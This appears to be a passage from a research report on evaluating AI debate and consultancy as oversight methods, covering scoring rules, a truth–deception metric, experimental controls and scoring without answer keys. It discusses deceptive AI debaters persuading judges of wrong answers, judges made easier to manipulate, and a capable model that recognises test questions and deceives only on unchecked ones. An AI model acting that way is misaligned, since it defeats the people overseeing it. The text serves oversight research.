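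Researchers shouldn't pay judges for how much their answers improve. A judge could then earn more by deliberately giving a bad first answer, much like audience members who vote against their own side before a debate so they can switch to it afterward. Paying for each answer separately removes this incentive.

The change in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), isn't a proper score, because anyone paid by it would do best to report the most extreme probability allowed. It does suit the purpose Recchia and colleagues used it for, which was to measure how far people moved towards the correct answer during online research. They limited probabilities to between 1 and 99 per cent so that nobody's score was infinite.

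Proper rules can also rank two imperfect judges differently. Suppose one judge assigns the right answer a probability of 95 per cent on one question and 5 per cent on another, while a second judge assigns it 30 per cent on both. The first has the better average Brier score (0.45 against 0.49, where lower is better), but the second has the better average log score (−1.20 against −1.52, where higher is better). The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so it may be the better choice when acting on one would do serious harm. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

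### Comparing a truthful agent with a deceptive one

A judge may score highly while providing no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI model says. In a quick check on school mathematics problems, one model chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would be more than 90 per cent accurate, even though the judge would believe a lying model just as readily.

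Something like this may have happened in an earlier study that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, in which people working with an AI model did better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't, though people may also have sent more messages on harder questions.

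The benchmark therefore asks how much better a model does by telling the truth. Researchers run each question twice, once with an agent arguing for the right answer and once with an agent arguing for the wrong one. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer in the first run, and *p*𝒻 the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference is

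ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*𝒻.

If a judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everyone, the difference is zero.

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. But in a debate where identical debaters write at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript. The score difference then depends only on how much the judge believes the right answer, as ordinary measures of a judge's accuracy do. In consultancy, the score difference can differ greatly from accuracy, which depends on how often the consultant lies.

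Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They based their version on Brier scores, so it runs from −2 to 2 and can't become infinite.

| Method | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

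When the judge decides alone, the "agent" scores higher the more the judge already agrees with it. Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was modest. When the scores are converted back into probabilities, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85 per cent after a simultaneous debate and 81 per cent unaided.

The researchers blame consultancy's poor result on letting the judge and consultant interact, which seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate.

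The measure relies on models that argue truthfully or falsely on request, and a model that is deceptive for its own reasons might lie more skilfully. It is also an average, so a method could score well while occasionally rewarding a disastrous lie, and the researchers suggest looking at the worst cases too. The log version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge who believes truthful agents 8 per cent of the time and liars 6 per cent also gets 0.29. Such a judge could still help to train a model, but the verdicts would be unreliable.

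### What the measures leave out

| Measure | What it reveals | What it hides | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | Where the judges ended up | What they believed before, and whether they are right | No |
| Vote shift | The net movement of opinion | Whether it went towards the truth, and how many people switched each way | No |
| Accuracy gain | How many more judges are right than before | Confidence, and the balance of corrections and corruptions | Yes |
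| Log score, before and after | Whether the judges' probabilities improved | How a different or more deceptive debater would have done | Yes |
| Truth–deception difference | How much more a model earns by being truthful | Whether the verdicts are reliable enough to act on | Yes |

A researcher testing a training method should report both the truth–deception difference and the log score, because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. The log score matters more to anyone who wants to act on the verdicts.

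### Designing a before-and-after experiment

A good score can still credit a debate with changes that would have happened anyway. People asked a question twice may think harder the second time, or guess again and drift towards chance. To measure this, researchers need a group that answers twice, with the same delay, but reads no debate in between. The effect of the debate is then

(change in the debate group) − (change in the no-debate group).

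Carro and colleagues had no control group. If people who saw no debate had started at the same 41 per cent accuracy and risen by five points, only 11 of the 16 points in the study's main result would have been due to the debate. Recchia and colleagues did have a control group, but its members also saw the AI's answer and researched it online. Comparison with that group can show whether extra guidance helped, but not what would have happened without the AI. Asking people for an answer at the start could also make them defend it, so another group should answer only at the end.

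About half of the judges should start with the right answer, because the same rates of correction and corruption can raise accuracy in a group that starts mostly wrong and lower it in a group that starts mostly right. Carro and colleagues balanced their judges' general beliefs, but the groups still differed in how many judges began with the right answer to the specific question. Assigning judges to groups at random after they give their first answers would make those numbers more similar.

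Each debater should argue for the right answer in half of the debates, and each side should speak first in half of them. In the 2025 study of AI debaters' own beliefs, judges favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. If the debaters write at the same time, researchers only need to show each transcript in both orders. If they take turns, researchers have to run the debate again with the order reversed, since the second speaker has already replied to the first.

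The same study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Swapping sides doesn't remove this advantage, because two copies of a model share the same beliefs. If the model knows the right answer, the true side has the advantage in both versions of the debate. A model that could argue just as persuasively against its beliefs might convince judges of wrong answers more often than the experiment suggests.

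Each judge's answers before and after the debate should also be linked. In the debate-only group of Carro and colleagues, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. McNemar's test uses only these 23 people and gives the probability that 23 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 1 in 400. If the researchers had only had the totals, 38 of 92 right before and 53 after, they would have had to treat the two votes as if they came from different people. The probability of a rise or fall that large by chance would then be about 1 in 37.

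Finally, researchers should ask judges for their verdict again some days later, without showing the transcript. A judge who understood a demonstration can work through it again, while one who was swayed by a good performance may go back to the old answer. The later verdict can therefore help show why the judge changed their mind, even if a supervisor who acts at once may not care whether the belief lasts. Carro and colleagues didn't describe any later test. Measuring at more points can also separate the causes of a change. Recchia and colleagues asked people for their probabilities before they saw the AI's answer, just after, and again after their research, and so found that the research itself increased confidence in wrong answers.

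### Scoring without known answers

None of these controls solves the problem that accuracy, log scores and the truth–deception difference require known answers, while oversight matters most when the answers aren't known.

The most direct way to score a debate for oversight is to test judges on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Recchia and colleagues did this with expert-checked questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. People without the relevant expertise were right 73 or 74 per cent of the time, and the AI model 75 per cent. The researchers needed the known answers to find out that always trusting the model would have worked just as well.

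Developers could mix such questions in with the real ones during training and stop when the judge's accuracy on them starts to fall. This would probably catch tricks that work on almost any question, such as the authoritative tone that Alice learned. But if a judge makes no mistakes on 100 test questions, the error rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3 per cent. The real questions may not be similar, since people can write answer keys only for questions that somebody can already answer. A capable model might also recognise the test questions and deceive the judge only on the others.

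Tests are more informative if they check the judge's reasons as well as the verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, many with experts' notes on their errors. One set contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentify the error. A judge who accepts those arguments would get full marks on a test that checks only the verdict. Judges who find the real flaw are more likely to do well on harder questions than judges who have only learned what bad answers usually look like.

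*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores answers without an answer key. It counts an answer as correct unless a critic identifies a specific error that a judge with limited resources confirms. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the last. Tested on eight models in mathematics, the method produced stable rankings that agreed well with conventional benchmarks. The rankings also held up when weaker models replaced people as the final judges.

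Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may survive because nobody found the flaw. Debate works only if critics can find the flaws in wrong answers and judges can recognise them. Their standard assumes both, so it is a poor way to test debate itself. An obfuscated argument would pass both the debate and the test because nobody would find its flaw.

A judge's settled opinion is even weaker evidence, because a person can stop changing their mind without being right, as a commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out. Hubinger proposed ending the process when further arguments no longer change the prediction of what the judge will think. Irving and colleagues likewise treated opinions that keep swinging as a warning that a debate isn't working.

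Researchers could hold debates about the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, record the judges' probabilities and score them when the results come in. Forecasting sites already work this way, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score. Neither the judge nor the debaters could look up the answer beforehand, and the questions could be as hard as the researchers liked. However, this method is slow and works only for claims whose truth will eventually become known. Researchers might not find out whether an AI system would betray its users in some rare situation until that situation arises.
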